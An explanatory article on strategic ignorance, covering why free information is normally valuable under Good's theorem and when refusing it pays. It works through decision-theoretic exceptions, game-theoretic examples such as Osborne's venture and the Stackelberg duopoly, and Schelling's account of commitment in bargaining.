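# Strategic ignorance: when refusing free information pays for causal reasons

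## Why is free information normally worth having?

Strategic ignorance means staying uninformed on purpose because other people will respond better to someone who does not know. It looks like a mistake because of a well-known proof in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the facts. The proof shows that an agent choosing alone can never expect to lose by looking at free information before it chooses. Information is "free" if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunity. If an agent does well to refuse free information, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false in its situation.

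The result is usually named after the British statistician I. J. Good, who published it in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the note to a puzzle posed by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and much more about the race. On the view Ayer was attacking, a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, so both figures are correct. Ayer asked why, then, anyone would rather bet on the figure based on more evidence. Good answered that the better-informed bettor has the higher expected utility, meaning the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Frank Ramsey had already reached this result in two pages of notes from the 1920s that he never published,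 as had Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 article and Leonard Savage in his *Foundations of Statistics* of 1954.

### The proof

An agent has to choose one act, A, from a menu. u(A, K) is the utility of doing A when the state of the world is K, and Pr(K) is the probability the agent gives to that state. Before choosing, the agent can make an observation, which will have exactly one of several possible results, e. Σₖ means the sum over all states, Σₑ means the sum over all results, and maxₐ means the highest value that any act on the menu reaches.

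If the agent decides now, it picks the act with the best average, and can expect

> maxₐ Σₖ Pr(K) u(A, K).

If it looks first and sees the result e, it replaces Pr(K) with Pr(K given e), the probability of the state in the light of that result. (This way of changing one's mind is called conditionalization.) Then it picks the act that is best by the new probabilities. The agent does not yet know which result it will see, so the prospect of looking is worth the average over all of them:

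> Σₑ Pr(e) maxₐ Σₖ Pr(K given e) u(A, K).

Pr(e) multiplied by Pr(K given e) is just Pr(K and e), the probability that both hold, so this simplifies to

> looking first: Σₑ maxₐ Σₖ Pr(K and e) u(A, K).

The value of deciding now splits up along the same lines, because Pr(K) is the sum of Pr(K and e) over all the results:

> deciding now: maxₐ Σₑ Σₖ Pr(K and e) u(A, K).

The two expressions differ only in the order of summing over the results and taking the best act. An agent that looks first can take the best act for each result, while one that decides now must take a single act for all of them. If A* is the best single act, then for any given result the best act scores at least as well as A*, because A* is one of the available acts. The sum over all results is therefore at least as high for looking first as for deciding now, and it is strictly higher unless one act is best whatever the agent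 sees.

*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, illustrates this step with a government that wants the highest total income and must pick one tax regime for the whole United States. If the government may instead choose a regime to suit each state, the total cannot fall, since it could always give every state the same regime. Savage made the same point in a passage that Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "the person is free to ignore the observation".

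### A racing tip

Ahmed and Salow consider a bet that pays $1 if the racehorse Red Rum wins and loses $1 if he does not. The bettor can also decline the bet and get nothing. If she thinks Red Rum is as likely to win as not, betting and declining both have an expected payoff of zero.

Now suppose she is offered a free tip that is right 80% of the time, whether the horse is going to win or lose. Half the time the tip will be "win". She then puts Red Rum's chances at 0.8 and bets, with an expected payoff of $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60. The other half of the time the tip will be "lose", his chances fall to 0.2, and she keeps her dollar. Her expected payoff with the tip is therefore 30 cents. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after an observation minus the expected utility of deciding without it. Without the tip her expected payoff is zero, so the tip is worth 30 cents to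 her.

She can still regret hearing the tip. One time in ten, it will be "win" and the horse will lose, costing her a dollar on a bet she might otherwise have skipped. Good's theorem is only about what she can expect beforehand, so it doesn't guarantee the result on the day.

How much the tip is worth depends on what she thought to begin with:

| Probability of a win before the tip | Best expected payoff without the tip | Expected payoff with the tip | Value of the tip |
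|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 0.60 | 20 cents | 40 cents | 20 cents |
| 0.75 | 50 cents | 55 cents | 5 cents |
| 0.90 | 80 cents | 80 cents | 0 |

In the last row, she is so confident that even after a "lose" tip she gives the horse about a 0.69 chance of winning. She bets either way, and a tip that cannot change what she does has no value, though it does no harm either.

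### Comparing one observation with another

Good compared looking with not looking. The mathematician David Blackwell had already asked more broadly when one observation is better than another for everybody, whatever they have to decide. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) treated an experiment as a list of the probabilities of the possible results in each state of the world. He called one experiment more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, a statistician can use the first to achieve any pattern of expected losses achievable with the second.

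That definition is hard to check directly because it covers every possible decision problem. Blackwell linked it to a simpler condition. Experiment α is more informative than experiment β if one can imitate β by running α and then scrambling its result at random, using a rule that doesn't depend on the true state. In 1951 Blackwell proved this in general, but he proved the converse only for problems with two states and left the other cases open. Economists now call the full equivalence Blackwell's theorem. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains it, using the standard term "garbling" for the scrambling.

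If a messenger garbles the racing tip by reversing it one time in four, the tip the bettor hears is right 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), and at even chances its value drops from 30 cents to 15. If the messenger ignores the tip and reports a coin toss instead, the message is worth nothing. Good's theorem follows from this extreme case, because garbling can turn any experiment into an uninformative one, so any experiment is at least as good as none.

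Many pairs of experiments have no such ranking. Suppose one tipster identifies half of the future winners, another identifies half of the future losers, and both otherwise keep quiet. If winning and losing are equally likely, a bettor who stands to win $1 or lose $3 gains 25 cents on average from the first tipster and nothing from the second. If she stands to lose only 50 cents, the first is worth nothing to her and the second is worth 12.5 cents. Which tipster is better depends on the bet, but looking is at least as good as not looking for any bet.

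### What the proof takes for granted

The proof relies on several assumptions, each of which can fail. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility with a single probability function, updates by conditionalization, and learns exactly which result occurred. It also assumes that the observation is free and that the act of looking does not itself change the probabilities of the states.

The proof depends on expected utility because it assumes that the best acts for each separate result also make the best overall plan. Some people care more about the spread of possible outcomes than expected utility theory allows. As Ahmed and Salow point out, such a person may like that plan less than acting without the information, and so prefer not to look. Whether these preferences are rational is an old dispute, but they do not make refusal sensible for an agent that maximises expected utility.

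The theorem requires the agent to be sure in advance that it will update by conditionalization. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms uses the case of Ulysses and the sirens. Ulysses expects that hearing the song will make him think the rocks are harmless, but he doesn't take this as a reason to think they are, so he does well not to listen. Skyrms holds that the theorem still applies when it is very vague what the agent will learn, provided that the agent trusts the learning process. For example, supposing that its later probability for a claim will be 0.7, its probability now should also be 0.7. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that agents often have good reason to be unsure how they will update, so rationality can require them to turn down free information.

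Ahmed and Salow argue that exact observation is a significant requirement, using the example of an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can rule out everything except the true position and its two neighbours. Someone offers her two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the number is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. Before looking, she rightly refuses both. Suppose the hand is at 53. After a glance she is left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so she gives "even" a probability of about 0.67 and buys the losing bet. If the number is even, she buys the bet on "odd" and loses that instead. She therefore loses 60 cents wherever the hand points, and could have known this before looking.

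The example works only if she cannot tell exactly what her evidence is, because if she knew that it left 52, 53 and 54, she could work out that the hand was at 53. Her confidence must also be spread fairly evenly over the three positions. If she gives the middle one 0.8 and its neighbours 0.1 each, looking is worthwhile again. The gap in the theorem is therefore narrow, and it depends on a contested account of perception.

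Other exceptions involve neither other players nor anyone's predictions. Good assumed that an agent assigns each event a single probability. If it assigns a range instead, the range may widen whatever the agent observes, and *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to the plausible decision rules for such agents. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, 2008) includes the case of an agent whose probabilities add up properly over finite collections of events but not over infinite ones. For that agent, a bet can look good overall but bad given every possible result. Some people also enjoy not knowing, like a theatregoer who tips a taxi driver so that he won't reveal how the play ends.

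### When looking changes the odds

The remaining assumption is act-state independence, which means that choosing an act must not change the probabilities of the states on which its payoff depends. This applies to the act of looking too, because the proof uses the same Pr(K) whether or not the agent looks. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a joke from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment but uses it up by lighting it early to make sure that it is dry.

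Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, gives a less drastic example. Suppose you can bet tomorrow that a car has more than 10 gallons of petrol in it. You can check today by starting the engine and reading the gauge, but the engine burns petrol. The reading takes no money or time, but getting it makes the bet slightly worse. Ignoring the gauge afterwards doesn't help, because the engine has already burned the petrol.

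Pruss first considers an independence condition that requires each bet to have the same expected payoff whether or not one looks, but rejects it because the purpose of looking is to raise that payoff. Someone who bets on a tossed coin for a one-dollar prize expects 50 cents if she doesn't look first and nearly a dollar if she does, because she bets on what she sees. The condition should instead be that running the experiment without learning its result leaves every bet as good as before, and that learning the result changes neither the chances of the various results nor what a bet is worth given each one.

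Seidenfeld illustrates the failure with a toy case in which the good state has a probability of 0.75 if the agent decides now and 0.60 if she decides to observe first. His case specifies only these two probabilities, but we can apply them to the earlier $1 bet and 80% tip by treating the good state as a win for Red Rum. From the table above, a bettor expects 50 cents if she declines the tip and 40 cents if she takes it, so declining is better by 10 cents.

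The tip is still informative. At a probability of 0.60, it raises her expected winnings from 20 cents to 40, but the drop from 0.75 to 0.60 has already cost her 30 cents. Good's theorem is correct that listening is better than refusing, 55 cents to 50, if the probability is 0.75 either way, but here listening lowers it. Even so, with this bet, refusing is better only if listening lowers the probability below 0.70. A perfectly reliable tip would be worth having even at 0.60, since she would then expect 60 cents.

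Listening may go with worse odds for a causal reason. For example, the tipster might be a stable hand who can judge Red Rum only by galloping him hard that morning, so if the bettor asks for the tip, the horse starts the race tired. The same can happen in games, because other players may change their moves once they know that someone has looked. Wheeler remarks that act-state independence is the first assumption to fail in game theory.

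In the other story, accepting a tip is only evidence about the horse. Suppose the bettor tends to accept tips on days when she has unconsciously noticed something wrong with the horse in the paddock. Her accepting doesn't affect the horse, but it is a symptom of trouble that is already there. In her records, horses like this one won 60% of the time when she accepted a tip and 75% of the time when she declined. If she calculates her expected payoff given that she listens and given that she declines, she gets 40 cents and 50 cents, as before. The arithmetic is the same whether a gallop tires the horse or her unease merely goes along with his being lame.

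Decision theorists disagree about whether to act on the second calculation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn it had performed. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both theories in a common form. Let K now stand only for the factors that the act cannot influence, and let u(A, K) be the average utility of the possible outcomes of doing A when K holds.

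| Evidential decision theory | Causal decision theory |
|---|---|
| V(A) = Σₖ Pr(K given A) u(A, K) | U(A) = Σₖ Pr(K) u(A, K) |

In the gallop case, the horse's tiredness is an effect of the choice, so it belongs inside u(A, K). That term is the same in both formulas, so both theories recommend declining. In the hidden unease case, whether Red Rum wins is one of the factors K. Under EDT, the probability of a win is 0.60 if she listens and 0.75 if she declines, so declining comes out 10 cents better and she should refuse the free tip. CDT uses the same probability for both choices. If she thinks she is equally likely to listen or decline, that probability is 0.675, which makes listening worth 47.5 cents and declining 35, so she should listen. Skyrms concludes more generally that Good's theorem fails for EDT but holds for CDT, provided the experiment itself does not disturb the state. His counterexample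 under EDT is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice.

EDT gives the bettor a reason to refuse the tip only if she can't feel her unease before she answers the tipster. If she can feel it, she already has the bad news, and the probability of a win is the same whether she listens or not.

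## How can a player lose by being known to know?

Good's theorem covers a bettor whose horse runs the same race whether or not she takes the tip. But when her payoff depends on what other people will do, taking the tip can change what they do. Game theory studies such situations. A game consists of players, the acts open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of acts. A player's best reply is the act with the highest expected payoff given what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's act is a best reply to everyone else's, so nobody can gain by changing only their own act. If the players may have learned different things about the state of the world, an equilibrium also has to specify what each player does after each thing they might have learned.

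### A venture and two swindles

Osborne (2000), in *An Introduction to Game Theory*, gives a small example in which better information makes a player worse off. Row chooses T or B and, at the same time, Column chooses L, M or R. There are two equally likely states of the world. Some of Column's payoffs depend on a number e, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2. With e = 0.1 the payoffs are these, with Row's first and Column's second:

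| State 1 | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

| State 2 | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Osborne gives only the numbers, but a story makes them easier to follow. Row can join Column in a business venture (B) or stay out and get 1 for certain (T). Column can run the venture honestly (L), which pays them 2 each if Row joins, or she can try one of two swindles (M or R). Only one swindle works, and which one depends on the state. If Row joins, the right swindle pays Column 3, the wrong one pays her nothing, and Row gets nothing either way. If he stays out, Column gets at most 0.3.

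Suppose neither player knows the state. If Row joins, a swindle picked blindly gives Column an even chance of 3, or 1.5 on average, while honesty gives her 2. If he stays out, the swindle gives her 0.15 on average and honesty gives her 0.2. She does better to be honest whatever Row does. Row can work this out, so in the only equilibrium he joins and they get 2 each.

Now suppose Column learns the state and Row knows that she has. This is a known observation, meaning that the others know a player has looked but may not know what it saw. In state 1, R now gives Column a higher payoff than honesty whether Row joins (3 against 2) or stays out (0.3 against 0.2). In state 2 the same is true of M. She will therefore swindle in either state, and Row would get nothing by joining. He stays out and gets 1, and Column gets 0.3. The information lowers her payoff by 1.7 and Row's by 1. For any e that Osborne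 allows, Column's payoff falls from 2 to less than 1.5.

If Column instead observes secretly, Row still thinks she is ignorant, so he joins. She then picks the swindle that works and gets 3.

Column's payoff therefore depends on two things, what she knows and what Row does:

| | Row joins | Row stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Column does not know the state | 2 | 0.2 |
| Column knows the state | 3 | 0.3 |

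Column is better off knowing the state whatever Row does, as Good's theorem implies. She loses because Row withdraws when it is known that she observes the state, which moves her from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one. Knowing the state would have raised her payoff from 2 to 3 if Row had not withdrawn, but the withdrawal lowers it to 0.3.

Row withdraws because he knows that Column can now tell the swindles apart. He stays out in both states without learning what she saw, and he would still stay out if someone told him the state too.

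In the terms of the previous section, act-state independence fails here. Column's payoff depends on Row's choice, and Row chooses differently if he sees her look. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* makes the general point that competitors are part of a decision-maker's environment, and that an experiment on nature can modify them. Because Column's looking causes the change in Row's choice, causal and evidential decision theory agree that she should decline to look if she can only do so in full view of Row.

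Column cannot avoid the loss by promising to ignore what she sees. If Row believed her and joined, she could get 3 from R instead of 2 from L in state 1, and 3 from M in state 2. As Osborne notes, there is no steady state in which she ignores her information. Someone deciding alone can always disregard a tip, because nobody else is acting on a guess about whether she will. Column could keep the 2 only if something visibly bound her to that promise, and bargainers use such limits deliberately.

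### How good does the information have to be?

In Osborne's example, Column learns the state for certain, but the example extends to a tip that is right only some of the time, like the racing tip in the previous section. After hearing a tip that is right with probability q, Column expects 3q from the swindle it points to if Row joins and 0.3q if he doesn't. In both cases, the swindle beats honesty only when q is above 2/3.

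| Accuracy of the tip | Column's payoff if Row knows she has it | Column's payoff if Row thinks she has none |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 2.10 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 2.40 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 3 |

A tip that is 60% accurate does no harm, because Column wouldn't act on it and Row knows that she wouldn't. She would act on a 70% accurate tip, which raises her payoff by 0.1 if Row doesn't know she has it but lowers it by 1.79 if he does. The harm depends on whether the tip would change her behaviour enough to change Row's, and a tip can do that while being almost no use to her. Among tips accurate enough to change Row's behaviour, the more accurate ones do slightly less harm.

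Outsiders can profit from this. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) study a "maven", an outsider who has information relevant to a game but doesn't play in it. They ask which outcomes the maven can make the unique equilibrium by passing information to the players, and use the answer to define the information's value to the maven. In the venture, a maven who knows the state can leave both players with 2 by saying nothing, or reduce Row to 1 and Column to 0.3 by telling Column in front of Row. Column would pay up to 1.7 to prevent this, and Row would pay up to 1. If the maven could tell Column without Row knowing, Column would pay up to 1 for the same fact.

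### Neyman's objection

Game theorists used to describe such examples as cases where a player loses by getting more information while everyone else's information stays the same. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that they were wrongly comparing equilibria of two separate games, one in which the player is ignorant and one in which the player is informed. Neyman holds that the two situations can be compared only as parts of one larger game, and proves that in such a game a player is not worse off in equilibrium when only that player's information is refined.

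The venture becomes part of a larger game of this kind if chance decides whether Column learns the state, and Row knows the odds but not whether she learned it. If there is a 30% chance that Column is informed, Row expects 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from joining, which is more than his safe 1. He joins, and Column gets 3 if she is informed and 2 if she isn't. If the chance is 60%, Row expects only 0.8 from joining, so he stays out. Column then gets 0.3 if she is informed and 0.2 if she isn't. In both cases she does better informed than ignorant, because Row's choice cannot depend on whether she is informed.

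In the original comparison, Row's information also changed, because he learned that Column had looked. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, read Neyman as arguing that a player may prefer not to receive information because the others would know that the player was receiving it. The argument refutes the idea that knowledge by itself can hurt a player in equilibrium. It also shows that a statement like "Column is better off ignorant" is incomplete unless it specifies what Row believes.

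Column can still be right to refuse. Suppose she first decides, in front of Row, whether to look, and they then play the venture. This is also a single game, and working backwards gives her 0.3 if she looks and 2 if she doesn't, so she declines. This is consistent with Neyman's theorem, because Row knows something different in each case. Someone who must choose between being seen to look and being seen not to look is choosing between the two situations that Neyman would not let the theorist compare in isolation. It is harder to say how often anyone can be *seen* not to look, since the 60% case shows that Row's suspicion also hurts an ignorant Column.

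*Ability and knowledge* (Gossner 2010) gives another explanation of why Row reacts. More information gives a player a larger set of strategies, because the player can make their act depend on what they learned. An ignorant Column has three plans. An informed one has nine, since she can pair any of three acts in state 1 with any of three in state 2. The nine still include "be honest in both", but one of the new plans picks the right swindle in each state, and that plan deters Row. Gossner also proves the converse, that any enlargement of a player's strategy set can be represented as an increase in what the player knows. In this sense, knowing more is formally equivalent to being able to do more, so Column can lose by knowing too much just as she can lose by having a weapon in her pocket.

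### Games in which knowledge cannot hurt

In a two-person zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Better information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff in such a game, even if the opponent knows about it. Each zero-sum game has a value, which is the amount one player can guarantee on average whatever the other does, and also the most the other can be forced to give up. A player who learns something can still play as before, and the old guarantee still holds because it never depended on how the opponent plays.

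Column's payoff of 2 depended on Row joining, and she could guarantee herself only 0.2 whatever Row did. Information raised that guarantee to 0.3 but lowered the payoff she actually got.

Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, work through a zero-sum case. Player 1 chooses top or bottom, and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 at top-left in both states, and at bottom-right in state 2 only. Every other combination pays nothing. If the states are equally likely, their formulas give:

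| Who knows the state | What player 1 wins on average |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 |
| Player 1 only | 1/2 |
| Both players | 1/4 |

When nobody knows the state, bottom-right is worth 1/2 on average, and player 1 can guarantee herself 1/3 by playing top a third of the time and bottom otherwise. If she alone knows the state, she plays top in state 1 and bottom in state 2, which wins half the time whether player 2 goes left or right. Knowing that she is informed doesn't help player 2. If both know the state, player 2 goes right in state 1, so player 1 wins nothing there. She wins half the time in state 2, so she averages 1/4 overall.

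So player 1 loses from news that reaches both players, because in a zero-sum game whatever helps her opponent hurts her. Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that shared news can raise or lower a player's payoff by any amount, and can alternately do both as more arrives, subject only to a rule about how the effects add up. If only one player learns, the only restriction is that finer information is never worth less.

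The result still holds when a player reveals information by using it. In their other paper, Lehrer and Rosenberg consider a zero-sum game repeated many times in the same state, with both players' moves announced after every round. Suppose the informed player 1 in the example always played top in state 1 and bottom in state 2. Player 2 would soon infer the state and play right in state 1 and left in state 2, and player 1's average payoff would fall towards zero.

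Let u(p) be the value of a single round when nobody knows the state and state 1 has probability p. In this example u(p) = (1 − p)/(2 − p). By a theorem of Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, the informed player's best long-run average is the height, at the true starting probability, of the lowest concave curve on or above u. (A curve is concave if a straight line between two of its points never rises above it.) Here u is already concave, so her average is u(1/2) = 1/3, the same as if she had never looked. Knowing the state adds 1/6 to her payoff in a single round but nothing to her average over a very long series. In a long series she does best to play as though she didn't know the state, which she can do safely, although Column could not.

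*Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* extends the finding to games in which each side has private information, where each player still gains from knowing more.

However, Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997) point out in *'I Don't Want to Know !'* that this exemption holds only if the players start from the same beliefs, and that a slight departure from common beliefs or from zero-sum payoffs can be enough for a player to refuse information. If the players disagree about the odds, one player's expected gain no longer equals the other's expected loss, so the argument from guarantees no longer settles what happens in equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games, the paper gives examples of almost every pattern, with information benefiting everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. The venture with a known observation fits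 the last pattern, since Row and Column both lose.

### When the players want the same thing

In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) identify a class of games in which all the players benefit from more information. In these games, given what the players know, a single payoff combination is best for everyone at once. They prove that this combination is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with coarser information is better for any player. A decision-maker acting alone is a special case, so the result covers Blackwell's setting.

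The venture fails the condition because Row's favourite outcome is an honest partnership, which pays 2 each, while Column's is a successful swindle, which pays her 3 and Row nothing. There is also a partial converse, which concerns sets of possible payoffs without a common best point. Without such a point, information may still be harmless in a particular game, but there is no general guarantee that it will be.

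Even when players have a common best point, information can leave them worse off. Suppose that two hikers get 1 each if they both take whichever of two paths is open, and nothing otherwise. With no information they can expect at most 1/2. If both learn which path is open, they can get 1, but it is also an equilibrium for both to take the blocked path, since neither gains by switching alone. The theorem guarantees that the informed hikers have an equilibrium at least as good as anything they had before, but they may not play it. The 1997 paper reports that information can be unwelcome even in coordination games, where one would expect public information to help.

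Osborne's second example shows how much can depend on what players know about each other's knowledge. Two players each choose to be bold or cautious. They get 2 each if both are bold, 1 each if both are cautious, and 0 if they differ, except in a state called α. There, the first player gets 3 by being cautious when the second is bold, so she is cautious whatever the second player does. In the two other states, β and γ, she wants to match the second player's choice.

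The first player knows whether the state is α, but cannot tell β from γ. The second player can recognise γ, but cannot tell α from β. A player who is unsure between two states gives a probability of 3/4 to the one that comes first in the alphabet. The equilibrium then follows in steps:

1. In α, the first player is cautious.
2. When the second player thinks the state is α or β, he gives at least 3/4 to his partner's being cautious. Boldness can earn him no more than 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, and caution earns at least 0.75, so he is cautious.
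3. When the first player thinks the state is β or γ, she gives at least 3/4 to the second player's being cautious, so by the same arithmetic she is cautious too.
4. In γ, the second player knows that his partner will be cautious, so he is as well.

They end up with 1 each in γ, although both want to match there and each knows that the other does. If all of this were common knowledge, so that each also knew that the other knew it, and so on, both being bold would be an equilibrium and would give them 2 each. But the first player does not know that the second player knows what she wants. The second player's problem is therefore the reverse of Column's, since he loses because his partner doesn't know that he knows. Osborne adds that other payoffs and beliefs would single out the bold equilibrium instead, so uncertainty about others' knowledge does not always lead to the worse outcome. Bassan,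 Gossner and Zamir conclude that interactive knowledge, rather than knowledge by itself, is what matters in games.

### When the better-informed player earns less

Column's loss is the difference between her own payoffs in two situations. This is easy to confuse with a difference between the payoffs of two players in the same situation, one of whom knows more. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) gives an example of the second kind, a game in which the player with perfect information earns less than the player with a crude signal.

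Two players each decide whether to invest. A player gets 0 for not investing, θ if both invest, and θ − 1 for investing alone. The number θ represents economic conditions and is equally likely to be −1, 2 or a middle value between 1/2 and 1, which we set to 0.75. Player 1 sees θ exactly. Player 2 sees only a signal, which is "bad" when θ is −1, "good" when θ is 2, and equally likely to be either when θ is 0.75.

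Player 1 stays out when θ is −1 and invests when it is 2, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 follows the signal, because investing after a bad signal loses money on average even if player 1 invests in the middle case, and investing after a good signal makes money even if player 1 doesn't. In the middle case, player 2 is equally likely to invest or stay out, so investing is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.25 to player 1, compared with 0 for staying out.

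The players earn the same when θ is −1 or 2. In the middle case, player 1 always invests but does so alone half the time, for an average of 0.25. Player 2 invests half the time and never alone, for an average of 0.375. Over all three cases, player 1 averages 0.75 and player 2 about 0.79. Player 1 knows the conditions but is quite unsure what player 2 will do in the middle case, the only one where it matters. Player 2 is unsure of the conditions but can predict that player 1 will invest in that case.

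Awaya and Krishna then let θ take any value on a continuous scale, with a signal that switches from mostly bad to mostly good around a chosen threshold. The result holds when θ varies widely enough, the signal switches sharply enough, and the threshold lies between 1/2 and 1. With a sharp signal and a threshold below 1/2, the better-informed player earns more.

Player 1 is still better off learning θ, even though player 2 knows that player 1 has learned it. Awaya and Krishna state that their result does not concern the value of information to a player, and an informed player may earn less than a less informed rival while still gaining a great deal from the information. If player 1 knew nothing about θ and player 2 still had the signal, player 1 would do best to invest every time. That would earn only about 0.08 on average, because player 1 would be investing alone whenever the signal was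 bad. Learning θ raises the average to 0.75.

### Seeing the other player's move

So far the players have learned facts about nature. A player can also learn what another player has done, and this can hurt the player who learns it if the other knows in advance that they will find out. The standard example is the Stackelberg model of two competing firms.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If one firm produces q, the other's best reply is to produce (12 − q)/2. When they choose at the same time, each produces 4 in equilibrium, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16.

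Now suppose the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own. The first firm knows that its rival will adapt, so it produces 6, and the second firm's best response is to produce 3. The price drops to 3. The first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9, so seeing the move has cost the second firm 7. Ignoring what it saw wouldn't help, because if it produced 4 anyway, the price would fall to 2 and it would earn 8.

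Looking secretly would neither help nor hurt the second firm. The first firm would produce 4, the second would see the 4 it already expected, and both would earn 16. In other games, the second mover gains a lot from seeing the first move. A player who sees the other's coin in matching pennies wins every time, as one would expect in a zero-sum game. The second firm can lose by being known to look because its rival can then profit by influencing how much it produces.

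If the second firm cannot see the first firm's output, and the first firm knows this, the first firm can no longer make its rival produce less by producing more itself. The second firm produces 4 whatever the first firm does. If the first firm produced 6, the price would fall to 2 and it would earn 12, instead of the 16 it earns by producing 4, so it goes back to producing 4.

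## How does not knowing strengthen a bargainer?

A bargainer who is sure to hear the other side's final offer has the same weakness as the second firm in the Stackelberg example, because the other side can count on him to adapt. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained the source of this weakness and described several ways a bargainer can gain by being unable to hear, understand or discuss what the other side says.

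Schelling studied the part of bargaining where more for one side means less for the other. A buyer and a seller would usually both rather trade than not across a range of prices. Each would accept the worst price in that range if the alternative were no sale, and each knows this about the other. So whatever price they are discussing, at least one of them could still give way, and the other knows it. Schelling argued that one side can settle the price by giving up its own ability to give way: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short note from 1993, he says he hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, though not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it.

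A commitment here is a visible, irreversible limit on one's own later choices. Schelling's example is a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying so won't persuade a seller who knows he would pay more, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can only choose between $16,000 and no sale.

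The seller's one way out is to offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and to threaten that otherwise she will sell at $16,000 and he will collect nothing. The bet is therefore safest if the third party is hard to reach.

### The house sale as a game

To see what ignorance adds, suppose that the seller would accept as little as $15,000, and count everything in thousands. A sale is then worth 5 to the two of them together, and the price divides it. The buyer can commit to paying no more than 16, and the seller can commit to taking no less than 19. If neither commits, assume that they meet in the middle at 17.5. If both do, there is no sale. The buyer's payoff comes first:

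| | Seller commits to 19 | Seller does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer commits to 16 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Buyer does not commit | 1, 4 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If the seller commits first and the buyer learns of it, he can yield and get 1, or commit to 16 in reply and get nothing, so he yields and she gets 4. If she had held back, he could have committed and left her with 1. Whoever commits first therefore wins. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which reprints the essay as a chapter, Schelling (1960) treats the power to commit in such a game as equivalent to having the first move.

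The seller's commitment works only because the buyer hears about it. Schelling next imagines that the two must bargain by letter. A commitment binds its writer on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Their letters may cross, leaving both bound to incompatible prices.

Suppose the seller knows that no message can reach the buyer before he decides. Committing to 19 can no longer make him yield, because he won't know she has done it. If she can't hear from him in time either, each decides without knowing what the other has done, as if they were choosing simultaneously. This game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, and in each of them one side commits while the other holds back.

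The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side commits with a probability that makes the other indifferent between committing and holding back. If the seller commits with probability p, the buyer expects 4(1 − p) from committing and p + 2.5(1 − p) from holding back. These are equal when p is 0.6, and since the payoffs are symmetrical, the buyer also commits with probability 0.6. Both commit, and so reach a stalemate, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and each side's expected payoff is 1.6.

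| What the buyer can hear | Equilibrium | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's commitment | Seller commits, buyer yields | 1 | 4 |
| Nothing | Buyer commits, seller holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing | Seller commits, buyer holds back | 1 | 4 |
| Nothing | Both randomise | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Being unreachable takes away the seller's advantage of moving first, but it doesn't guarantee the buyer the better deal. In equilibrium he gets at least the 1 he would have got by listening. But the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the two will play, and if each expects the other to hold back, both commit and get nothing.

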